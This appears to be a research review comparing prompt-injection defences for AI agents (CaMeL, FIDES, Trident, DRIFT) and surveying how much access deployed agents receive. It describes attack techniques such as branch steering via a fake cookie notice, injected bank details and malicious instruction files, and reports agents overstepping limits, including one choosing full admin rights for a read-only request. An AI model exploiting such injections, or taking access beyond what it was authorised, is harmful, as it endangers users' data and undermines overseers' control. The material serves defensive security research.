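With GPT-5-mini as both planner and executor, the system completed 70.2% of tasks. Replacing only the planner with the smaller GPT-5-nano reduced this to 48.7%, while replacing only the executor gave 71.8%. With Google's models, the executor mattered too. The system completed 64.4% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, 33.8% with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, and 40.8% with the older model as executor. The planner still mattered more, consistent with Foerster and colleagues' comparison of nine planners for computer use. An isolated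 planner can't inspect the accounts or revise its plan as freely, so its quality should matter at least as much.

Dong and colleagues also removed the planner's and executor's record of earlier steps, which makes it harder to respond to results. Pairs of GPT-5 models lost 11 to 16 points, while pairs of Gemini 2.5 models lost 30 to 40. Restoring the record to the planner alone recovered most of the loss. The smaller drop for GPT-5 may mean that better models lose less when feedback is missing. However, the GPT-5 and Gemini models also came from different companies, and DeepSeek's older models lost only 8 to 18 points.

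### How the tests make the gap shrink

In every experiment where the gap narrowed, the agent without isolation improved little or not at all. It scored 84% with both GPT-4o and o1 in Costa and colleagues' tests, and 72% with both GPT-4o and GPT-5 in Kolluri and colleagues' tests. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, it gained six points on AssetOpsBench and eight on MultiAgentDojo, while the agent with individual CaMeL gained 18 and 35. The gap is likely to shrink when only the isolated agent has much room to improve.

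Among the open models, success without isolation ranged from 17.5% to 93.8%. Both agents had plenty of room to improve, and the gap between them usually widened. The evidence therefore supports only a limited case for better planners. Isolated agents with strong reasoning models close much of the gap on tasks that ordinary agents have largely mastered. On harder tasks, where ordinary agents are still improving quickly, the gap could widen again before it narrows.

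The tool documentation that Peters-Gill and colleagues added also helps the isolated agent more, since an ordinary agent can see the output formats for itself. Without it, isolation will reduce usefulness more than these results suggest. Stronger models might be better at guessing undocumented formats, which would make the loss shrink faster as models improve, but all five models had the same documentation, so the results don't test this.

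Leaving out the data policies has a more predictable effect: it flatters the strongest models most. A policy costs an agent a task only if the agent would otherwise have completed it, and weak models fail many of those tasks anyway. As a rough estimate, suppose policies blocked 17 of the 97 tasks on MultiAgentDojo, as they did in Nikolaou and colleagues' AgentDojo experiment, and that each model would have completed those 17 at the same rate as it completed the rest with individual CaMeL. The gaps would change as follows:

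| Model | Gap without policies | Estimated gap with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14 points | 17 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 points | 41 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 points | 47 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 points | 26 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16 points | 25 points |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 would still lose far fewer points than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the improvement among capable models would remain. But GPT-5.5's gap would double, and about half of it would come from rules that better planning can't change. A planner that knew the rules could recover some of those tasks, as Prudentia's did with GPT-5, if the policy allows another way to complete them.

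## Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

Knowledge of the rules doesn't help a planner that can't predict which steps a task will need. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp. The agent finds the lamp, adds it to the basket and calls the checkout tool. The shop replies that it must verify the account first and has emailed a one-time code. An ordinary agent opens the inbox, reads the code, enters it and checks out again. A plan-then-execute agent can't complete the purchase if its program handles only an order confirmation at this point, because the program has no line that opens the inbox.

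A planner can prepare for this, because shops often send such codes:

```
reply = shop.checkout(basket)
if quarantined_model("Does the shop want a code from an email?",
                     reply, answer = yes/no):
    mail = inbox.newest(sender="shop.com")
    code = quarantined_model("Find the code", mail.body)
    shop.verify(code)
    shop.checkout(basket)
```

The task is still data-dependent, but the planner could list both cases in advance, so it didn't need to read the data first. Two studies from 2026 reached very different results on how far this can go. CaMeL completed none of 60 tasks in one study, while in the other a version of CaMeL operated a computer with plans it wrote before seeing the screen.

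### Sixty tasks that need a new plan

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks each in online shopping, software repositories and daily life. Every task contains at least one third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. For example, a checkout page requires a code, an invitation takes effect only after someone opens a link, or a repository rejects an upload until the agent has downloaded other people's changes. The average task takes 7.1 steps across about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps across one or two in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a change of plan.

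They tested CaMeL alongside two designs that can adapt. Progent's model updates its permission rules as results arrive. DRIFT starts with a plan based on the request, and a model decides whether each departure from it is acceptable. These are the shares of tasks completed without attacks:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
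| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 0% | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 0% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 28.3% |

CaMeL also scored zero with six other models. Its programs contained no code for the extra steps. Progent's model made mistakes assigning permissions among 33 tools on average, and these accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT depends less on its first plan than CaMeL does, but still enough to fail many tasks. A simpler defence, Tool Filter, picks the relevant tools at the start and removes the rest. It completed less than 9% of tasks with every model, because a request to buy a lamp, for example, doesn't suggest that the agent will need email.

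Without a defence, the three newer models in the lower half of the table completed 66% of tasks on average, and the three older ones 55%. With DRIFT, the newer models completed 13% and the older ones 33%, so the utility gap grew from 22 points to 53. CaMeL's gap grew from 55 to 66 points, and Progent's from 40 to 48. The gap was therefore wider with stronger commercial models on these tasks, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it tended to shrink on theirs. The reason for DRIFT's decline is unclear, and its scores are erratic. With GPT-5.1, for example, it completed 1.7% of tasks without attacks and 6.1% under attack.

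Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the tasks without isolation, about as many as GPT-4o. AgentDyn's fixed attacks succeeded against it 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and adaptive attacks have succeeded far more often. Its usefulness score is also hard to interpret, because Llama 3.3 70B, the model Meta built it from, completed only 10% of the tasks. Security training seems unlikely to account for the 45-point difference, so the two models may differ in something more basic, such as how reliably they format tool calls.

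Learned defences can be just as rigid as CaMeL. ProtectAI and PIGuard, two detectors that scan tool results for instructions, cut GPT-4o's success rate from 53% to 0% and 10% respectively. They failed to distinguish a shop's request for a code from an attack.

AgentDyn shows the limit of these designs on data-dependent work, but not how often users would reach that limit, because all its tasks are of that kind. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, since agents kept stopping to ask whether they should fetch a code. Some of those tasks would have succeeded if a user had answered. They also ran CaMeL from its official code, apparently without advising the planner to expect login codes or rejected uploads, though such advice can make a large difference.

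### Planning for an unseen screen

Foerster and colleagues studied work that looks even harder to plan blind. Their agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and the planner doesn't know which program is open, let alone where its buttons are. They told the planner to build each stage of its program from three parts:

1. Observe: the quarantined model describes what is on the screen.
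2. Verify: a second quarantined call compares that description with a condition from the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and reports whether it holds.
3. Act: the program follows the branch for that answer and clicks or types.

The planner received none of the answers. Its instructions included routines that many tasks need, such as dismissing cookie notices, checking whether a browser is already open, and trying a different description when the quarantined model can't find a button. The planner could therefore be used mainly for what was specific to each task.

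One task was to browse "the natural products database". GPT-5's plan first checked whether the screen showed a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop, and had a separate route for each. The right page was several clicks deep in a medicines website that was already open. Without firm advice to explore that site, planners tended to leave it and search the web for a different database they knew from training.

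All this made the plans much longer. They averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 19.8 under generic instructions and 4.9 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On the same 60 tasks, the agent solved 11 (18.3%) within three attempts with generic instructions and 35 (58.3%) with the new method. The number solved on the first attempt rose from 4 to 25.

The gain came from better instructions and an added verification tool. CaMeL may therefore have been able to complete some of the AgentDyn tasks it failed, since login codes recur there and a planner could learn to expect them. However, Foerster and colleagues developed their method by studying successful plans on OSWorld and tested it on the same benchmark, so it may suit those tasks better than others.

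### One attempt against several

In Foerster and colleagues' main results, isolated agents retain up to 57% of a large model's performance and improve on a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures compare several attempts with isolation to one attempt without it.

| Tasks solved | No isolation, one attempt | Isolation, one attempt | Isolation, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved | 109 of 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) in five |
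| All tasks that software can score, with UI-TARS | 60 of 339 (18%) | 51 (15%) | 77 (23%) in three |

The first row covers only tasks that Claude had solved without isolation in an earlier run, so the unprotected agent's score is 100% by construction. It would probably fail some of them on a second run, and the row leaves out any tasks that Claude had failed but the isolated agent could solve. A fair figure for one attempt could therefore be higher than 28%. But the earlier run also limited Claude to 15 steps. It scored 38% on OSWorld under that limit, compared with a published score of 58% with 50 steps. With more steps, the unprotected agent would have solved many more tasks, so isolation could have reduced its score by more.

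The second row avoids this selection. UI-TARS is a small open model that can operate a computer by itself. The isolated agent used it only to read the screen and solved 85% as many tasks on the first attempt as UI-TARS did alone, with considerable help from GPT-5, which wrote the plans. The 19% improvement is the relative difference between UI-TARS's score with one attempt (24.4%) and the isolated agent's score with three (29.0%). Both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as solved by default.

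Researchers can easily retry a task in a simulation because they can reset the computer and a program identifies the attempt that worked. A deployed agent can't take back an email it sent during a failed attempt, and someone has to judge which result is right. The planner doesn't learn from failed attempts, so Foerster and colleagues suggest that it could write several plans at once and merge them into one larger plan.

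Retries also explain GPT-5's lead among the nine planners compared. It solved 12 of 17 tasks when allowed up to five attempts at each. On first attempts it solved three, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro solved five each. GPT-5 gained the most from retries, while Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing similar plans, which tended to fail in the same way.

### Fixing the plan and hiding the data

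A planner in CaMeL can't change its plan or see the data. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the first restriction alone, using models that could still see the data. They ran three open models on four benchmarks covering web browsing, software repair and simulated household tasks. In one condition the model wrote a complete plan and followed it. In another it revised the remaining steps after each result.

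Replanning had a higher success rate than a fixed plan in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and a lower one in the other five. The average success rate was 32.6% with replanning and 31.7% with a fixed plan. On software repair, two of the three models did better with the fixed plan, by six to eight percentage points.

These results suggest that CaMeL loses usefulness mostly because it hides the data, and much less because it fixes the order of the steps. The comparison is loose, though, because the fixed plans for the household tasks had only about six steps and probably left many details for the model to work out during execution. A CaMeL planner has to specify those details in code.

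*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends full plans for websites with uniform pages and rigid rules, and step-by-step planning for sites that change or reveal only part of their content at a time. Its step-by-step agent recovered from errors more often.

### More branches, more choices for an attacker

Longer plans also weaken security, because each branch that depends on untrusted content is another opportunity for branch steering. An average of 1.9 branches depended on the quarantined model's output in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, compared with 24.2 in the observe-verify-act plans. Twenty-four yes-or-no branches allow 25 routes through a plan if each is nested inside the one before, but up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, if they follow one another. Control-flow integrity holds on every route, but some routes may still lead to results the user never wanted.

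*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls the missing guarantee data-flow integrity. An agent has this property if the outcome stays within what the user authorised, even when untrusted data determines which branch runs or what an action contains.

In one test, Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The plan included a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to a page the attacker had chosen. Such routines make plans more reliable, but an attacker who has never seen the plan can guess that it contains one.

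Two defences were each tested against a different version of the attack. One compared the model's answer with the structure of the page, and the other also consulted a second model about the screenshot. The first caught six of ten attacks but wrongly stopped four of 17 harmless tasks, while the second caught five attacks and wrongly stopped three harmless tasks. More serious attacks are harder to carry out. To redirect a payment, an attacker would need a plan that already includes a payment, and would have to deceive the quarantined model at least twice into giving consistent answers.

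Capability tracking can miss this kind of influence. Dongol describes a plan that sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers come from the trusted plan, so tracking only data flow marks them as harmless, although the recipient learns the answer. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels whatever depends on the choice of branch. This probably reduces usefulness further, since a policy that rejects untrusted values will then reject more actions inside branches.

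### Ways to change course

Prewritten branches cover only the situations the planner anticipated. Someone debugging a program, for example, can't know beforehand which files they will need to read. Xiang and colleagues point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that even a missing software package can break a fixed plan, and they argue that general-purpose agents must be able to replan and update their security policies as they work.

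Planning one step at a time is the most direct way to do this, but it brought little benefit in Foerster and colleagues' tests. Their adapted version of FIDES, which plans this way, solved 20 of 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five attempts, while their CaMeL version solved 25 and 39, respectively. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many. On a set of 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, the FIDES version cost $76 and the CaMeL version cost $5.

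The FIDES planner also needed some information from the screen to adapt. Foerster and colleagues let it see the answers to yes-or-no questions. A planner that asked enough questions could reconstruct everything on the screen, including an injection, so the researchers limited the number of actions and questions in each run.

DRIFT and Progent have a model decide whether a change is legitimate. This sacrifices less usefulness, but it gives up the guarantee, because an attacker can try to mislead that model too. DRIFT first has another model remove suspicious text, but Xiang and colleagues think an adaptive attacker could still steer the decision. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.1% of the time against either design with the three older commercial models in AgentDyn.

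Other validators compare the agent's actions with a prediction. *ActGuard* inspects a tool call more closely if the agent didn't predict it, but doesn't automatically block it. *PlanGuard* (2026) checks the agent's actions against those of an isolated planner. Its acknowledged weakness is tool-call arguments that depend on context. For example, if the agent pays an account listed on an invoice, a planner that never saw the invoice can't check the account number.

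### Rationing what the planner learns

*Trident* (2026) describes a design that lets the planner change course after every answer but never shows it untrusted text. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question and see the reply if the reply comes from a fixed list. Ordinary software charges each reply to a budget, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit and a choice among *k* options costs log₂ *k*. Success and error messages that an attacker could influence cost one bit each from a second budget. If the two budgets are β and σ, then for a given request and fixed randomness in the models, everything an attacker could write leads to at most

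2^(β + σ)

different courses of action.

Suppose a caterer's email contains an invoice and several other requests, and the user tells the agent to take care of them. The planner gets a one-bit answer on whether there is an invoice, and an answer of about 1.6 bits on which of three approved suppliers sent it. Before the email was opened, a third model chose the rules for this task using only trusted input. They allow one payment of up to $5,000, and the account number must come from the company's own record of the supplier. The agent can therefore find and pay the invoice, but an injected line with new bank details has no effect. An action that goes beyond the task's rules needs the user's approval, and the software refuses any such action that also breaks limits set by an administrator.

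The bound is loose in practice. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second, depending on the model. That would allow from tens of millions to tens of billions of courses of action. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so the security in those tests came from the rules, user approval and hiding the text.

The tests used ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks written for the purpose. In 22 of them, the user names the action, and the content the agent reads settles a condition or a choice. In 18, the content determines which actions to take and how many. In three, the user says little more than "do what this email says", and the other two don't depend on the content. The table gives results under attack, with every approval request granted.

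| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

Without attacks, GPT-4.1 completed about 86% of the tasks unprotected, 61% with Trident and 7% with CaMeL, so the utility gap was about 25 points for Trident and 79 for CaMeL. Under attack, Progent completed more tasks than CaMeL, but attacks on it succeeded 7% to 42% of the time across four models because it uses tool results to update its policies.

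CaMeL's score depended on more than how well it planned ahead. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, data policies that CaMeL's developers had written for AgentDojo blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract a value.

Trident completed a much smaller share of attacked runs when the content the agent read determined its actions. On the 18 tasks of this kind, it completed between 22% and 41% across the four models, compared with 89.5% on the other 27 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals did better than Trident on the 18 tasks, but it required the user's approval about twice per run. Its planner also read free text from untrusted sources in most runs, which left the user's judgement as the only protection.

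A sample of 48 failed runs suggests that better models could remove most of Trident's remaining losses. In 27 runs, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. In 18, the quarantined model answered wrongly or the planner stopped too soon. Only one run failed because it needed text that Trident hides. Letting the planner learn a few bits of information thus seems to turn a loss that no planner could avoid into one that a better planner might avoid. The results don't yet confirm that stronger models benefit. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, had the best score under attack, 74.2%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

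### Asking the user

Trident made about one approval request per attacked run on ReplanInject, and 6% to 9% of those requests showed the attacker's action. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything. Real users will fall in between, and Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands, were much closer to approving everything.

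Approval also takes the user's time and attention. When Trident was allowed at most one approval request, its completion rate under attack fell from 54–74% to 48–59%. An agent that must work overnight without its user would fail the tasks that Trident lost under this limit.

Some requests are too open-ended for any defence to determine which actions the user wants. If the user says to do whatever Jane's email asks, an attacker who can alter the email can add a request that looks like all the others. On ReplanInject's three tasks of this type, between 14% and 28% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user approved everything. *AutoDojo* (2026) found more broadly that defences became less effective as requests left more to outside content. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads an instruction to install a malicious package that looks relevant. Even a model that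 perfectly understood its user would have to find out whether the package was safe. Removing isolation would not let the agent do such tasks safely, so they are a poor argument against isolation.

### How common these tasks are

Estimates differ even for a single benchmark, AgentDojo. Li and colleagues count six tasks that need a new plan, while *Trident* uses Costa and colleagues' classification and counts 20 that are data-dependent. The larger number probably includes tasks where the content only determines which action to take from a set that a planner could list.

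*AutoDojo* sorts requests more finely, into three groups. The first states the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one the user has typed. The second states the action but leaves details to the content the agent reads, such as paying the bill in a named file. The third leaves the action itself to that content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. Plan-then-execute designs can often handle the second group if their policies accept the values from the content, but they fail on the third.

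The overall utility gap depends on whether six or 20 of every 97 tasks are of this kind. Suppose an isolated agent completes none of these tasks and an unprotected agent completes 72% of them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on AgentDyn. By the task-mix formula, these tasks would add about 4 points to the gap if there were six of them, and about 15 points if there were 20.

Researchers wrote all of these tasks, so neither count describes real use. Li and colleagues believe that open-ended work is becoming more common, and Foerster and colleagues believe that much computer work is less data-dependent than it looks. Both could be right, but neither group sampled what people ask agents to do. A proper estimate would need logs of real sessions in which someone had marked the steps a planner could not have foreseen.

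## How much access deployed agents are given

Product records show how much access people give to agents, but not which steps a planner could not have foreseen. If the delegation argument is right, we would expect people to give agents more access as models improve, because the work requires it. Access has widened, but better models explain only part of the change, and people often grant more than the work requires.

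### A year at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Claude now routinely has that access, and the company says its developers are more productive as a result. It also says that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing with capability and access.

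Greater capability can also lead a company to restrict a model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged that the model could do too much damage. The company expects models of similar ability to become suitable for broader release as defenders harden critical systems and safeguards improve.

A better model can also do more with the access it already has. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief describes an agent that helps engineers respond to incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a document for the review afterwards. In November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause in an error trace before any engineer arrived. It then used Slack to ask a second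 agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

This is one anecdote from a company that sells agents, but only the model changed, unlike in any of the usage figures below. It supports both sides of the argument. The agent became more useful within the same boundary, as the case for better planners predicts, but it did so by finding a way through the boundary that nobody had planned. Its permission to post in Slack also gave it access to whatever other agents would do on request. Clinton concludes that companies should set limits on access and actions without relying on what today's model can't do.

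### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic reported in May that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The rise could mean that newer models propose fewer bad commands, that people pay less attention, or that the two figures cover different prompts. Users do object when a question seems worth their time, and they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

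Many people stop approving an agent's actions one by one as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced advance approval with supervision during the work.

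This pattern looks like habit or growing trust, since new and experienced users could choose from the same models. Newer models may also have contributed, because the study covered only accounts opened after September 2025, and a user's 750th session came later than the tenth and may have run on a newer model. Users who reached 750 sessions in a few months were also unusually heavy users and may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

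The complexity of the task also affects how much access people give agents. On Anthropic's public API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A job with hundreds of steps is hard to approve one step at a time, so people doing harder work are more likely to give the agent standing permission, even if they trust it no more.

Standing permissions tend to be very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

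OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff. The company's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. Other frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits. A rule based only on a command's first word can't distinguish a script that reformats a table from one that uploads a mailbox, so a user who wants to run the first without interruptions has to permit both.

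*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners. About a third had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Deadlines also made people less careful. One developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Still, 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant administrator rights. These answers are self-reported, and actual behaviour is probably less strict.

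### Boundaries that let agents do more

When users ignore most permission prompts, a hard boundary can protect them better and interrupt them less. The operating system enforces the limits of Claude Code's sandbox, so the agent no longer needs permission for each action within them. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

Isolation therefore made the agent more useful than one that had to keep asking for permission, but not more useful than one that never asks. The gain depends on the choice of baseline, an issue Kolluri and colleagues also raised about their benchmark results. The 84% figure also refers only to prompts, and fewer prompts don't always mean more finished work. The nearest evidence on output comes from Claude Code's auto mode, which also reduces prompts. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes, but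 people who adopt such a feature early may have been more productive anyway.

Isolating an agent can also make people willing to give it more access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. By July 2026, an internal agent at Anthropic was writing more than half of the code that staff submitted for review. Clinton writes that Anthropic can run it safely mainly because it works in temporary virtual machines, separated from production keys and accounts, and because a person reviews every change before it is merged.

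OpenAI's staff likewise delegate a lot of work within limits. Codex runs with network access off by default, and the company's managed settings for its own employees require a sandbox. OpenAI lets the agent contact expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains (OpenAI, 2026). Web searches use stored copies of pages. Johnston and colleagues found that, under broadly these conditions, the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026. The heaviest 1% accumulated about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several agents at once. About 29% of the staff had five or more agents running at once at some point in a week, while 67% of users at other organisations never had two running at once.

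The comparison shows that people can delegate very heavily without giving agents open-ended network access. It doesn't show that the limits increased delegation, because OpenAI's employees also have unlimited use, plenty of training and colleagues who build the product.

Sandboxes work this well partly because most actions can run inside them. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Trębacz and colleagues point out that all 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval.

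A small share of actions can still affect a large share of jobs. At the rate in this sample, a job of 100 actions would need something outside the sandbox about seven times, and a job of 1,000 actions about 72 times. If these needs arose independently, 47% of ten-action jobs would stay entirely inside, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the 100-action jobs would. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so more of the long jobs would stay inside than this suggests. The calculation still supports one part of the delegation argument, that a boundary without exceptions will stop more jobs as they get longer, even if the individual actions are no more ambitious. OpenAI avoids most of that loss by letting another model grant exceptions, which makes security depend on a model's judgement again.

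### Where isolation got in the way

Anthropic loosened Claude Cowork's isolation to make it more reliable. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access only to a chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent loop, the program that calls the model and passes on its tool requests, outside the virtual machine so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

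Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other software on the same computer, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and tended to break after updates. Some could not work there at all, because they had to communicate with a database or another process on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install, and leaves company administrators to decide which to allow. This gave up more protection than moving the agent loop did, because the virtual machine no longer limits what those tools can reach.

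Neither change depended on a better model. A model can't start a broken virtual machine or reach a database that the boundary hides, however well it plans. This loss of usefulness will shrink only when engineers improve the boundary or make an exception to it.

Companies' security teams complained that the software they use to monitor employees' computers couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine, so isolating the agent also hid it from them. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

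Cowork's network rules had the opposite fault and permitted more than anyone intended. The leak through Anthropic's own servers happened because the rules checked where a request was going but not what it would do there. Anthropic now thinks of an approved domain as a "capability grant", meaning approval gives the agent every function it can reach at that domain. For example, if a company approves a code-hosting site so its agent can download a library, the agent could also publish the company's files there under someone else's account, unless another check prevents it.

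The number of approved sites is therefore a poor measure of access. Permissions can also be narrowed without making an agent less useful. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers only on behalf of its own user, so rejecting requests that carried anyone else's key closed the leak without blocking anything the product had to do.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for people at high risk, is much less selective. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it turns off or limits features including live web access, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. For a task that needs Agent Mode, retention is zero whichever model runs it. The utility gap also widens each time OpenAI adds a connected feature to ChatGPT and disables it in Lockdown Mode.

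Administrators can recover some of this usefulness by allowing specific apps and specific actions within them, but this brings back some of the risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that data may still leak through enabled apps.

### Access the work needs and access for convenience

A boundary makes an agent less useful on the current task only when it removes access the task needs, although removing other access may take up some of the user's time later. For example, summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository takes only two read-only tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that if the user logs in with a common type of broad access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, for every repository the user can access.

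One broad token saves the user from deciding what access to grant for each task. The next task may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. The agent's ambient access therefore covers everything the user might ask for.

In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) test directly whether a task needs a given permission. They run the agent on the task with its full set of permissions, then again from the same starting point without the permission in question. If both results pass the same functional tests, the task did not need that permission.

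In an example from Shi and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but a file in the project also contains an instruction to upload an archive to another computer. The agent can still rename the function correctly when the sandbox blocks that connection, so the upload was unnecessary. The researchers use such results to detect malicious instruction files. Their system flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

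The method can underestimate how much access an agent needs. If an agent can download a package from either of two sites, removing one at a time will make both look unnecessary, although the agent needs one of them. The method also requires a repeatable task and tests written in advance, so it suits a routine job better than the supplier bills, where the agent discovers what it needs as it works.

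Excess access is common among the add-ons that people install for agents. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tools, and confirmed that 6,590, or about 10%, went beyond what the user's task required. Just over half of those performed extra operations, and the others collected extra information.

Models differ in how often they pick more powerful tools than a task needs. Of the 11 models tested in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. Failures made such choices more common, because agents tended to switch to a stronger tool after a weaker one stopped working. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that listing each tool's level of privilege reduced these choices by up to 19.3 percentage points.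 On most models, this mainly delayed use of the stronger tool until the standard ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege possible prevented its use more often.

Capable models still choose more access than a task needs in real work. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

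Sometimes the agent has no way of knowing the limits of its authorisation. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output. When the researchers stated the rules and ran the tasks again, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

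This is encouraging for open-ended work, because a limit is easier to state in advance than a plan. The customer with the supplier bills can't list every account the agent will need to consult, but can easily write "don't change anyone's bank details". Such a rule isolates the agent only if software outside the model enforces it, but it gives that software a more precise limit to enforce than a list of whole applications does.

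### Whether better models caused the change

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) credits "stronger models and new product features" for the growing range of tasks that users delegate to Codex. The timing of this growth doesn't show how much each contributed, because OpenAI released desktop apps, free access and tools for office work in the same months as new models.

Over a 28-day period in mid-2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users of OpenAI's products used Codex, compared with 17% of users at outside organisations and nearly all of OpenAI's own staff. Johnston and colleagues argue that usage would be similar across these groups if it depended only on the model's capabilities. They point to differences in access to relevant files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing results. If they are right, access is partly a cause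 of delegation, because people can hand over more work once the agent can reach the files.

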